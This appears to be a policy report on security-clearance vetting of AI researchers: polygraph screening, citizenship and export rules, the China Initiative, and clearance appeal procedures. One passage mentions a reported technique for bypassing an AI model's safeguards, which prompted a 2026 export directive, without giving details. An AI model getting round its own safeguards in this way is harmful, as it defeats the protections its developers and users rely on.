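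Polygraph examiners disagree, and some claim an accuracy of 90 per cent or more. Part of the dispute concerns studies that use confessions to establish who was guilty. Iacono proposed a thought experiment to show that such studies could make even a useless test look accurate. Examiners usually press for a confession only after someone fails, so researchers seldom learn about guilty people who passed. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), in a journal of the American Polygraph Association, responds to that argument.

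The case against mass screening holds whether the examiners or the committee are right about the polygraph's accuracy. If the test flagged 90 per cent of spies and cleared 90 per cent of loyal employees, as the examiners' figure implies, then screening 10,000 people, 10 of them spies, would catch 9 spies and wrongly flag 999 loyal employees.

Several important spies have passed polygraph tests. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed one in 1994 while working for Cuba and kept spying until her arrest in 2001. But the test has also helped to catch spies. Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, did badly in routine tests in late 1995, which contributed to the investigation that led to his arrest a year later. These cases are too few to give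 a success rate.

People may also beat the test deliberately, since they can consciously influence everything the machine measures. The committee worried that the most dangerous spies would have the strongest reasons to learn how, and it could not establish whether examiners would notice. The National Research Council asked federal agencies for any classified research on beating the test, but their replies revealed none.

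### The Energy Department's scientists

The closest precedent for testing AI researchers is the Energy Department's polygraph programme at the nuclear weapons laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service, it grew out of intelligence that surfaced in 1998 suggesting China might have stolen weapons secrets. In March 1999 the department began its first polygraph screening, of about 800 employees and contractors in high-risk programmes. Examiners asked about spying, sabotage, terrorism, leaks, unauthorised foreign contacts and deliberate damage to government computer systems.

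In August the department proposed testing 3,000 people, and that autumn Congress told it to test 13,000. Laboratory staff protested, and in December Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said that 800 would be enough. Congress still expanded the programme again the following year. Eventually, more than 20,000 people could be required to take the test.

The Redmond Panel, a group of experts convened by the House Intelligence Committee, visited the laboratories in this period and found that many staff had a "very negative" attitude to the polygraph. The panel thought some of their objections were rational and others emotional. It suggested that scientists are most comfortable with precise and reliable methods, which the polygraph is not. Even so, it called the test an essential part of counterintelligence.

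Machine-learning researchers would probably object at least as strongly. Many of them build classification systems and routinely measure false positives, so they would recognise the problem at once. They could also leave more easily. A nuclear weapons designer has few other possible employers in the United States, but a good AI researcher can often find another well-paid job within weeks.

It is unclear how many scientists the programme drove away. The Redmond Panel described attitudes, and people who resent a test may still stay in their jobs. The National Research Council's committee warned that screening could lower morale and deter people with scarce skills from joining or staying, but it did not quantify the risk. For an AI laboratory, losing one or two central researchers might matter more than the average effect on morale.

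Despite the committee's findings, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed in April 2003 to keep screening, arguing that the department used a failed test only to start a further investigation. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, which has two of the laboratories, called the system an affront. Jeff Bingaman, the state's other senator, warned that officials could place false confidence in people who passed. By September Abraham's deputy was recommending that the department cut the number of people covered to about 4,500.

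The final rule of 2006 went further and ended routine screening without a specific cause. Staff would take a test if an evaluation suggested hidden foreign ties, if another agency required one for an assignment, if the department was investigating a particular incident, or if they were randomly selected. The department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–2007. It had to record each session on video and could not deny someone access because of the result alone.

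At the rates in the committee's table, testing 2,500 people instead of 20,000 would reduce false positives from about 3,200 to 400 on the sensitive setting, or from 78 to 10 on the lenient one. Testing people because of a specific warning sign should also raise the base rate, so a failed test would be more likely to be correct. The department kept the polygraph where it was most informative and spared most of its scientists. But this took seven years, and a company that alienated its researchers for that long could lose many of them.

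### Deterrence and confessions

Many defenders of the polygraph argue that, whatever its accuracy, people who expect a test are less likely to break the rules, and people who take one often admit things they would otherwise have hidden. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that NSA officials who decided clearance cases cared more about these admissions than about the test results. Background investigators may have no other way to discover an affair with a foreign official or classified papers in someone's garage.

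The National Research Council's committee accepted that polygraph screening probably has some value of this kind. It also thought random tests would deter people better than scheduled ones, because nobody could prepare for them. But there was no direct scientific evidence of how much difference screening made. The committee knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when tested on a real polygraph than on a dead machine they believe is real. The benefit comes from people's belief in the test, so it should shrink as they learn about the evidence. AI researchers can easily look up the committee's findings, so they might fear the test less than most people do.

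Admissions are also hard to interpret. If an engineer admits that she once took a colleague's prescription stimulant, an agency might count the test as a success, but the admission is weak evidence of whether she would sell model weights. In several studies, examiners could not reliably tell which question someone had lied about, even when they could tell that the person had lied. A spy who fails the test could therefore admit to something minor, satisfy the examiner and keep the job.

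The committee was most concerned about overconfidence among security officials. If they believe that everyone who passed is safe, they may relax other precautions. On the lenient setting, 8 of the 10 imaginary spies pass. An AI company that gave them wider access to its model weights because they passed would be worse off than if it had never tested anyone.

### Wider testing since 2025

The Trump administration has used polygraphs more widely, mainly to find people who leak information. AP's *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation* describes a 2025 memo from the defence secretary's chief of staff about an inquiry in which Defense Department staff could face tests. That October, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported on a draft plan for random polygraph tests in the defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff, which together have an estimated 5,000 or more personnel.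 Under the draft, anyone from four-star generals to administrative assistants could be tested. It is unclear whether the Pentagon adopted the plan.

In August 2026 officials told CBS News that some of the military's highest-ranking people had taken polygraph tests in an investigation of leaks about weapons stockpiles (CBS News, *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*). In October the Pentagon fired a lieutenant general, a senior planner on the Joint Staff, who was accused of leaking classified information (Stewart, 2026, *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information*). A Pentagon official then disclosed that the general had failed polygraph tests, and lawyers questioned whether the disclosure was legal (CBS News, *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws*). By late November the Justice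 Department was threatening its top officials with polygraph tests, according to McHardy (2026, *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*).

Polygraphs are better suited to investigating a single leak than to routine screening, because the investigation concerns a known event and a limited number of suspects. Leaking to journalists is also probably much more common than spying. Suppose that 250 of 5,000 staff, or one in 20, had leaked. At the committee's sensitive rates, random testing would catch 200 of them and wrongly flag about 760 others. This ratio is far better than for spies, but almost four in five people who failed would still be innocent. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, writes that 27 years at the CIA left him wary of the certainty that the tests seem to offer.

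The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the Pentagon's plans as part of a wider effort to find officials who talk to reporters or whom the administration considers disloyal. Cleared AI researchers might reasonably fear similar questions, especially if they criticise government policy in public or know journalists who cover their employer.

### What private employers may do

An AI company that adopted clearance-style vetting for its unclassified work could ask staff about their debts and foreign contacts, but it could not routinely check the answers with a polygraph. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that employees or applicants take a lie-detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses.

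The Employee Polygraph Protection Act lets an employer request a test when investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employer must reasonably suspect that the employee was involved, and the employee must have had access to the property in question. The employer must explain its reasons in writing beforehand, and it cannot dismiss someone for failing or refusing the test unless it has other evidence. After someone copied a model's weights, for example, a company could ask an engineer to take a test if logs linked her account to the copy, but it could not test the whole research team to look for a suspect.

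The national-security exemptions are much broader. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act does not restrict federal agencies from testing their own employees. It also lets the government test contractors' staff who work for intelligence agencies, do nuclear defence work, or have duties involving access to Top Secret or special-access information. The San Francisco engineer would therefore lose the Act's protection against a government test once she joined a Top Secret project, even while working for a private company.

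The law would apply differently if the government asked companies to vet researchers without classifying their work. The White House memorandum of June 2026 allows agencies to help willing companies with personnel vetting, but it cannot override a statute. A company that told staff on unclassified projects to take a polygraph test at a federal office would probably break the law, because the Act covers employers who indirectly cause a test as well as those who conduct one. Congress could add an exemption for people with access to the most capable models. Without one, the government would have to bring researchers into classified work before it could make polygraph tests a routine condition of their jobs.

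## Non-citizens and researchers with ties abroad

The San Francisco engineer can apply for a clearance because she is a US citizen. A colleague who is an Indian citizen and a US permanent resident cannot apply, however clean his record is. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* traces the citizenship rule to Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995. The rule would exclude far more AI researchers than debts or drug use would, without officials having to open files on them.

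### What a non-citizen can get instead

Under the rule for contractors on the government's eCFR website, a non-citizen can get a Limited Access Authorization only in "rare circumstances". The person must have unique or unusual skills that a particular contract urgently needs, and the authorization is allowed only if no citizen who has a clearance, or could get one, is readily available. There seems to be no public count of how many the government grants.

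DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* sets out the procedure. The colleague's company would first need an export licence or a written decision that the government may disclose the information to him. The official responsible for the contract would have to endorse the request, and the company would need an approved plan for controlling the technology. DCSA would then investigate him as thoroughly as someone seeking a Top Secret clearance, although the authorization would not allow access above Secret. It would cover one project and end with it.

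Such an authorization would be little use to a foreign cryptographer, because it does not cover intelligence information or communications security (the protection of the government's own messages), and a new attack on widely used encryption could easily involve both. The cryptographer could become a citizen instead, but permanent residents usually have to wait five years before they apply, and many Indian and Chinese researchers have already waited years for a green card.

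### Birthplace, education and citizenship

Only citizenship determines who can apply for a clearance. Birthplace matters mainly because people born abroad are more likely to have relatives there, and a foreign degree matters even less. Published figures often combine these categories. For example, Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. That group could include an American with a master's degree from Oxford and someone who came from Shanghai as a child and has been a citizen for 30 years.

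The best-known figures on Chinese researchers are based on education. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that, in a sample of authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, 27 per cent of those working at US institutions had a first degree from China and 31 per cent had one from the United States. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives a Chinese share of 38 per cent for top researchers in 2022. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* gives a share of about 35 per cent for American-based authors at NeurIPS in 2025. The article calls these people Chinese-born, but the figure is based on their degrees.

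Reports about particular teams tend to give birthplace rather than citizenship. The 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). Some of the 11 may well be US citizens by now.

The most useful citizenship figures come from a federal survey of people with American doctorates. The table shows the citizenship status of the 31,050 employed computer science PhDs living in the United States in 2023. Its data are from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*.

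| Status | People | Share | Can they apply for a clearance? | Do they count as foreign persons in export law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born citizens | 10,850 | 35% | Yes | No |
| Naturalised citizens | 10,050 | 32% | Yes | No |
| Permanent residents | 7,350 | 24% | No | No |
| Temporary residents | 2,800 | 9% | No | Yes, unless they are protected refugees |

Two-thirds of these PhDs are immigrants, but only about a third could not apply for a clearance. A companion table, *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation and citizenship status*, covers 76,900 people with doctorates in any field who work as computer and information scientists. A similar share of them, 30 per cent, are non-citizens.

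### How many researchers the rule would exclude

Nobody publishes the citizenship of staff at the leading AI companies, so the next table applies the 33 per cent from the survey to all three cases. The survey leaves out people with foreign doctorates, who are probably less likely to be citizens, and engineers without a doctorate, who may be more likely to be. The table includes columns for 20 and 45 per cent to allow for that uncertainty, but these margins are arbitrary.

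| Case | People | Ineligible at 20% | Ineligible at 33% | Ineligible at 45% | Naturalised citizens at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 500 | 100 | 165 | 225 | 160 |
| Laboratory | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,650 | 2,250 | 1,600 |
| Broad | 30,000 | 6,000 | 9,900 | 13,500 | 9,600 |

The broad case is probably worse than the middle estimate because it includes doctoral students. Temporary visa holders earned 58 per cent of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to the think tank ITIF (2025). If 6,000 of the 30,000 people were students, 58 per cent of them visa holders, and a third of the others were non-citizens, about 11,400 people could not apply. Many of those students would otherwise have stayed in the country. The university association AAU reports that 32,650 of the 44,450 temporary visa holders who graduated between 2017 and 2019 were still there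 in 2023.

AI companies are also hiring more people from abroad. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had 59 certified applications for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, up from 10 a year earlier. OpenAI had 63, up from 20 (Business Today, 2026).

The citizenship rule would exclude about 16 times as many laboratory staff as a 2 per cent denial rate. A company could move some of them to other work, but in the narrow case it might lose a third of the people who understand a particular system.

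### Relatives in China

Naturalised citizens can apply, but many will have to address concerns about relatives abroad. Under the foreign-influence guideline in SEAD 4, a relative abroad raises a concern if the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure, manipulation or divided loyalty. Adjudicators look at what the relative does, how close the applicant is to them, and whether the country is known to target Americans for secrets. A mother in Shanghai raises more concern than one in Toronto because China is known to do this.

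Even a loyal applicant might give in if Chinese officials detained her mother or threatened her mother's pension. She can reduce the concern by showing that a conflict of interest is unlikely, or that her ties to the United States are so deep and longstanding that she would put its interests first. The appeal board for contractors' cases has held that people with close family in a hostile country have a very heavy burden of persuasion.

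Mei and Jun are hypothetical engineers applying for clearances. Mei came to the United States at 18, became a citizen 12 years ago, and has an American husband, two children and a house in Oakland. She phones her parents, retired teachers in Chengdu, once a month. Jun became a citizen two years ago. He owns a flat in Beijing, which he could sell, and talks every week to his brother, whose job at a military research institute is outside Jun's control. An adjudicator could reasonably grant Mei's clearance and deny Jun's, even if Jun has a perfect record of protecting his employer's secrets.

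The guideline would affect a large group. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Citizenship status of foreign-born STEM workers* (2026) counts about 250,000 naturalised citizens and 238,000 non-citizens among workers from China and Hong Kong in all science and technology jobs. If the proportions are similar among AI researchers, a clearance requirement would exclude nearly half of those born in China, and the rest would have to answer questions about their relatives.

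### Exports that never leave the building

Export law can also keep foreign staff from doing work that requires no clearance. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in the same room, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, and the employer may need a licence for it.

Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology could be diverted. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. According to Just Security, exceptions allow some releases to citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. The government's policy is to refuse Chinese citizens licences for military technology.

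Permanent residents do not need a licence, so a licence requirement would affect far fewer people than a clearance requirement. At the survey's rate of 9 per cent, about 450 of the 5,000 laboratory staff would be foreign persons, compared with 1,650 who could not apply for a clearance.

### The Anthropic directive of June 2026

Until 2026, AI companies mostly had to worry about foreign access to particular documents, code or model outputs. On 12 June that year, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

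Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws, and said other public models could find the same ones. It called the directive a misunderstanding.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, calls the legal basis for the controls novel in two ways. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

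On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not from the one for Fable 5. On 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

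The restriction lasted 18 days, and foreign employees lost access whether or not they had done anything wrong. A person denied a clearance can respond by producing a tax record or explaining a friendship, but this directive gave individuals nothing to rebut. A similar restriction could be imposed again, since the withdrawal covered only those two models. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had already considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

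The NSA's draft rules could have a longer-lasting effect on foreign cryptographers, who might lose access to their own work, as a source in the Geo News story warned. A cryptographer who has spent a year on a proof could still remember most of the argument after leaving the company, and losing access could give her a new reason to work abroad.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, shows how an effort to catch spies can lead to prosecutions over disclosure. Prosecutors set out to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but they also charged academics with hiding from American agencies that they had Chinese jobs or funding.

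The department never published a full list of cases. In December 2021 reporters at MIT Technology Review assembled a database of 77 cases against 148 people, about 88 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned research integrity issues such as academics' disclosures. Forty people had pleaded guilty or been convicted. Another 95 still faced charges, but the authorities could not reach 71 of them, most of whom were abroad. The cases against the other 13 had ended without a conviction.

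Results differed sharply by type of charge, as some of the best-known cases show.

| Charge | Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who sought aircraft-engine technology | Convicted; 20 years in prison |
| Economic espionage and trade-secret theft | Xiaorong You, a chemist who took formulas for drink-can coatings | Convicted; 14 years in prison |
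| Hiding Chinese ties from a grant agency | Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Acquitted after a mistrial |
| Hiding Chinese ties from a grant agency | Gang Chen, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Prosecutors dropped the case |
| Hiding Chinese ties from a grant agency | Feng Tao, University of Kansas | Convicted, but judges overturned every count |
| False statements and tax offences | Charles Lieber, Harvard University | Convicted; two days in jail, already served, and house arrest |
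| Hiding military ties on visa forms | Five visiting researchers, including a doctoral student in machine learning | Prosecutors dropped the cases in July 2021 |

Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, writes that prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and dropped nearly all the charges. This is an overstatement, because several academics pleaded guilty, but prosecutors did have a much weaker record in cases about undisclosed foreign ties than in theft cases. When the Justice Department ended the programme, known as the China Initiative, the official in charge said he had found no racial bias in its decisions, but that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

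A clearance requirement would create more opportunities for this kind of error. For example, if a researcher forgot to list a lecture in Nanjing on the questionnaire, an investigator might think the omission was deliberate.

### Fear and departure

Chinese-born scientists noticed these prosecutions. In a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists at American research universities, 42 per cent of those of Chinese descent felt that the government had racially profiled them, compared with about 9 per cent of other scientists.

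Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin faculty members between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent were avoiding new applications. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages could be too high.

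The same study used the affiliations on published papers to measure departures. The number of scientists of Chinese descent who gave up an American affiliation for a foreign one rose from about 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Some of this increase reflects the larger number of Chinese scientists in the United States, better jobs in China and the pandemic, so these counts do not show how many left because of the prosecutions.

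Younger researchers may respond by not coming to the United States at all. *Building a Wall Around Science*, a 2024 study by Robert Flynn and colleagues, found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. Those who did attend became 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead.

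AI researchers already established in the United States mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked or studied at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Given the sample size, the true share who stayed is plausibly between about 79 and 92 per cent. Even so, many more Chinese-born scientists seem to think about leaving than leave.

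Even a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China, where he founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company's Kimi models compete with American ones, and many American start-ups build on them.

These researchers stayed while they could still do the work they wanted. A clearance requirement would take that work away from non-citizens, so the 87 per cent figure is probably a poor guide to how many would stay. If one in ten of the 1,650 ineligible laboratory staff joined a foreign competitor, 165 people would take their knowledge with them, which could be a bigger leak than the one the requirement was meant to prevent.

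### Screening professors by computer

The Pentagon already screens academics who do unclassified research for it, even though they do not need clearances. Officials review the outside funding and foreign affiliations that researchers disclose. Sternstein reports that writing a paper with someone in China is not enough to lose a grant.

Careful vetting is difficult on a large scale. An inspector general found that the Pentagon had two people overseeing the vetting of 27,000 research awards. If they had to check every award once a year, they would have about nine minutes for each. The Pentagon has since said that computers will screen the researchers.

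Software can read 27,000 disclosures, but it may not be able to distinguish a secret job in Beijing from a week of lectures there. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, told Sternstein that such tools were extremely useful for finding patterns, but that human analysts should assess context and intent. If the Pentagon keeps only a few analysts, they may have little time to question the software's results.

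### The case for caution about China

The security concern is well founded. Just Security describes Qiming, a Chinese recruitment programme that has pursued leading foreign researchers, including people with no previous ties to China. Recruitment is usually legal, but it gives a government many chances to ask recruits for more.

Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago as a student and gave Chinese intelligence background information on engineers and scientists it might recruit, some of whom worked for defence contractors. He later joined the US Army Reserve through a programme for immigrants with useful skills, after falsely denying any contact with a foreign government. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. His case supports checking applicants' foreign ties, but it also shows that a spy can lie about them when applying.

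Returning researchers have helped Chinese companies too, although China needs them less than it once did. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied 356 researchers credited on papers by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China, but more than half of the 356 had never held a position outside China, so keeping Chinese researchers out of American laboratories would not affect them.

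Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, made the broadest attempt to compare the risks. His *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021) identified 1,485 people who committed such crimes between 1990 and 2019. The annual chance of being among them was about 1 in 2.2 million for people born abroad and 1 in 13.1 million for people born in the United States. Investigators may look harder at immigrants, which could explain part of the sixfold difference, and the count includes illegal exports as well as spying.

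If that ratio held in the broad case of 10 insiders among 30,000 researchers, with non-citizens six times as likely as citizens to be insiders, about seven or eight of the 10 would be non-citizens. A citizens-only rule would remove them, along with nearly 9,900 innocent people, or about 1,300 for every insider. The polygraph's sensitive setting would catch about as many insiders and wrongly flag half as many people.

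The remaining insiders would be citizens, and China recruits them too. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, and Ron Rockwell Hansen, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, were both Americans who had held Top Secret clearances. Courts sent both to prison in 2019 for helping Chinese intelligence.

### What discrimination law allows

American law generally lets the government reserve clearances for citizens but gives private employers less freedom. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits them from discriminating by race or national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting people over their citizenship status, but it protects only citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and some permanent residents.

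Both laws make exceptions for government security requirements. If a classified contract requires a clearance, a company can turn down the Indian colleague because he cannot get one. But a company that chose to adopt a citizens-only rule might not qualify for the exceptions. The White House memorandum would be a weak defence, because it does not require companies to exclude anyone.

Companies have faced legal action for being too cautious about export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents while checking whether export controls applied to them. The same year, the department sued SpaceX for allegedly discouraging refugees and people granted asylum from applying for jobs. SpaceX denied wrongdoing, and the department dropped the case in 2025.

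Someone on a temporary work visa has less protection. The immigration statute does not stop a company from rejecting all such applicants, although some courts have let non-citizens sue under an older civil-rights law. Title VII still covers visa holders, so a company that hired French and Indian engineers on temporary visas but rejected every Chinese one would have to show that a government security requirement forced it to reject them.

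## How a denial is challenged inside the government

Non-citizens usually have no denial to challenge because nobody can sponsor them for a clearance. A citizen who works for a government contractor can challenge a denial at a hearing, largely because William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, sued the government in the 1950s.

### William Greene and the unseen witnesses

In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of an engineer who had joined a military equipment company in 1937 as a junior engineer and risen to general manager. The Court noted that Greene had designed a rocket launcher the Navy used for years. He had also held Top Secret clearances, which a military board revoked in December 1951 because of reports that he had associated with Communists and visited the Soviet embassy in the 1940s. Greene explained that the Communists were friends of his former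 wife and that he had gone to the embassy to sell his company's products. The company's executives supported him, and a review board cleared him for Secret work.

In April 1953 the Navy Secretary overrode that decision without a hearing, and the company had to dismiss Greene. He waited a year for another hearing, which he lost. By then he was earning $4,700 a year as an architectural draftsman, down from $18,000, because he could not find work in aeronautics without a clearance. The boards relied on confidential reports that he was not allowed to read, and their members normally met neither the informants nor the investigators who had interviewed them.

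The government argued that informants would stop talking if it had to identify them. Chief Justice Earl Warren answered that people need to see the evidence against them because witnesses can be forgetful, malicious or prejudiced. The Court ruled only that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to use secret witnesses to take away someone's job. It did not decide whether the Constitution forbids such witnesses in clearance cases.

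President Eisenhower supplied the authority eight months later with Executive Order 10865, *Safeguarding Classified Information Within Industry* (1960). It gave contractors' employees the right to receive written reasons, have a hearing and a lawyer, and cross-examine most witnesses against them. It also authorised some exceptions. Greene had to return to the Supreme Court in 1964, in *Greene v. United States*, to establish his right to compensation for lost pay.

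### A contractor's case today

Suppose DCSA is unwilling to clear the San Francisco engineer because of her recent cannabis use and her stake in the Canadian start-up. *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Program* (eCFR, 1992) sets out the procedure. She receives a Statement of Reasons, which lists the allegations in as much detail as national security permits. She has 20 days to return a sworn answer that admits or denies each allegation, and she must request any hearing in that answer. If she misses the deadline without good cause, DOHA can close the case and refuse the clearance. According to old figures from ClearanceJobs, about one person in ten never replies.

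If the answer is convincing, the government's lawyer, called Department Counsel, can withdraw the statement and end the case early. Otherwise, an administrative judge decides the case. These judges are Defense Department lawyers, but the department's general counsel has a duty to protect their independence.

If neither side wants a hearing, the judge decides from the written record. The engineer gets a copy of the government's evidence and has 30 days to respond. This is cheaper and less frightening than a hearing, but the judge never meets her. A hearing is probably worth the trouble when her honesty is in dispute, since the judge can watch her answer questions.

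The researcher gets at least 15 days' notice of a hearing. Jones's *DOHA Hearings* says it usually takes place by video call. She can bring a lawyer or a relative, or attend alone. Before the hearing she can ask for documents that DOHA controls, unless they are privileged, but she has no general right to search other agencies' files. The judge can't issue subpoenas, so a former manager who thinks highly of her but doesn't want to get involved can decline to testify.

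The same problem can help her. If a neighbour told an investigator that she used cannabis every day, and she denies it, the judge normally can't consider the neighbour's statement unless she has a chance to cross-examine the neighbour.

There are two exceptions for statements. An agency head can certify that the witness is a confidential intelligence informant whose exposure would substantially harm the national interest. Or the Defense Department can find that the statement appears reliable, that ignoring it would substantially harm national security, and that the witness is dead, seriously ill or unavailable for another reason that the defence secretary or agency head accepts. The judge can also consider classified records that the engineer can't see, if the general counsel finds them relevant and important enough. In all these cases she receives a summary, and only the defence secretary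 or agency head can make a final decision against her, after personally reviewing the file. This requirement for personal review should discourage officials from using secret evidence routinely, but the summary may omit details she needs to show that a witness is mistaken.

Department Counsel has to prove only the facts the engineer disputes, and only by "substantial evidence", which Jones notes is a lower standard than "more likely than not". She must then persuade the judge that the facts should not bar her from a clearance. If she admits to using cannabis four months ago, the government does not have to prove it, and the hearing is about whether she has stopped. Adjudicators must resolve any remaining doubt against her, as they do when they first decide a case.

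The judge issues a written decision with findings on each allegation. Either side can appeal to a three-member Appeal Board. The engineer has 15 days from the date on the decision to give notice of appeal and 45 days from that date to file her arguments. The board takes no new evidence, so a helpful bank record she finds a week after the judge's decision will probably come too late. The board looks only for harmful error, such as a finding that no reasonable person could have reached on the evidence, and it gives weight to the judge's view of who was telling the truth.

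A researcher who loses can't reapply until a year after the judge's decision. An employer then has to sponsor her again, and the head of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals can refuse to reopen the case, which adds another year.

### Time, money and results

DOHA publishes no average duration for contested cases. Jones describes a software engineer who received a Statement of Reasons on 9 May 2025 and a judge's denial 266 days later, on 30 January 2026. The government was shut down for 43 of those days. In another case, DOHA's *Appeal Board Decision* (2026) came 343 days after the Statement of Reasons. Two cases can't establish what is typical, but they suggest that a contested case can easily last most of a year. The investigation and first decision take months before that.

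There are no official figures for legal fees either. If a lawyer charged $400 an hour and spent 40 hours on the answer, the evidence and the hearing, the bill would be $16,000. The engineer would not get this back, even if she won. She could claim lost earnings only if she showed by clear and convincing evidence that they resulted from the Defense Department's gross negligence rather than an ordinary mistake.

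Statistics on outcomes are poor. According to old figures from ClearanceJobs, 35,000 to 40,000 cases reached DOHA each year, and DOHA approved about 96 per cent of them without issuing a Statement of Reasons. That would leave roughly 1,400 to 1,600 statements a year. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2014) counted 2,499 revocations of contractors' clearances in the fiscal years 2009 to 2013, or about 500 a year, but this excludes people who never held a clearance.

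DOHA publishes its judges' decisions with names removed, but it does not publish an overall success rate. The Department of Homeland Security, which uses a different process for its own employees, told GAO that 24 employees appealed revocations to its final appeal board in fiscal 2013 and one got the clearance back.

### Federal employees and intelligence work

Executive Order 12968 gives federal employees written reasons, access to documents, a lawyer at their own expense, a personal appearance and an appeal to a three-member panel. Unlike the order for contractors, it does not mention cross-examination. Contractors' employees are covered by both orders, so an engineer at an AI company may have stronger rights than a government scientist on the same project.

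| | Contractor seeking Secret or Top Secret access | Federal employee | Contractor seeking intelligence or special-programme access |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person is heard | Before the judge's decision | Usually after a first decision against them | Depends on the agency |
| Cross-examination | Yes, with exceptions | Allowed at the Pentagon, not at Homeland Security | Executive Order 12968 does not guarantee it |
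| Who decides | DOHA judge, then its Appeal Board | The employing agency or its appeal board | The agency responsible for the access |

An employee may lose work after the first decision, before meeting anyone who can reverse it. At the Pentagon, a DOHA judge hears the employee's appeal but can only recommend a decision to an appeal board. GAO found that most employees never saw that recommendation. The Army and Air Force boards then sent short memoranda that gave almost no reasons.

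GAO also found that some parts of Homeland Security let employees question witnesses and others didn't. It asked the department to make the rule consistent. According to GAO's record of its recommendations, the department did so in 2015 by denying the right to everyone.

The last column of the table could matter most for AI researchers. Intelligence about other countries' codes is often Sensitive Compartmented Information, which requires approval beyond a Top Secret clearance. Special access programmes have similar extra controls, and DOHA's contractor procedure covers neither kind of access. The engineer could therefore win her Top Secret case at DOHA and still be unable to join an NSA cryptography project.

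### The hearings that the Pentagon cancelled

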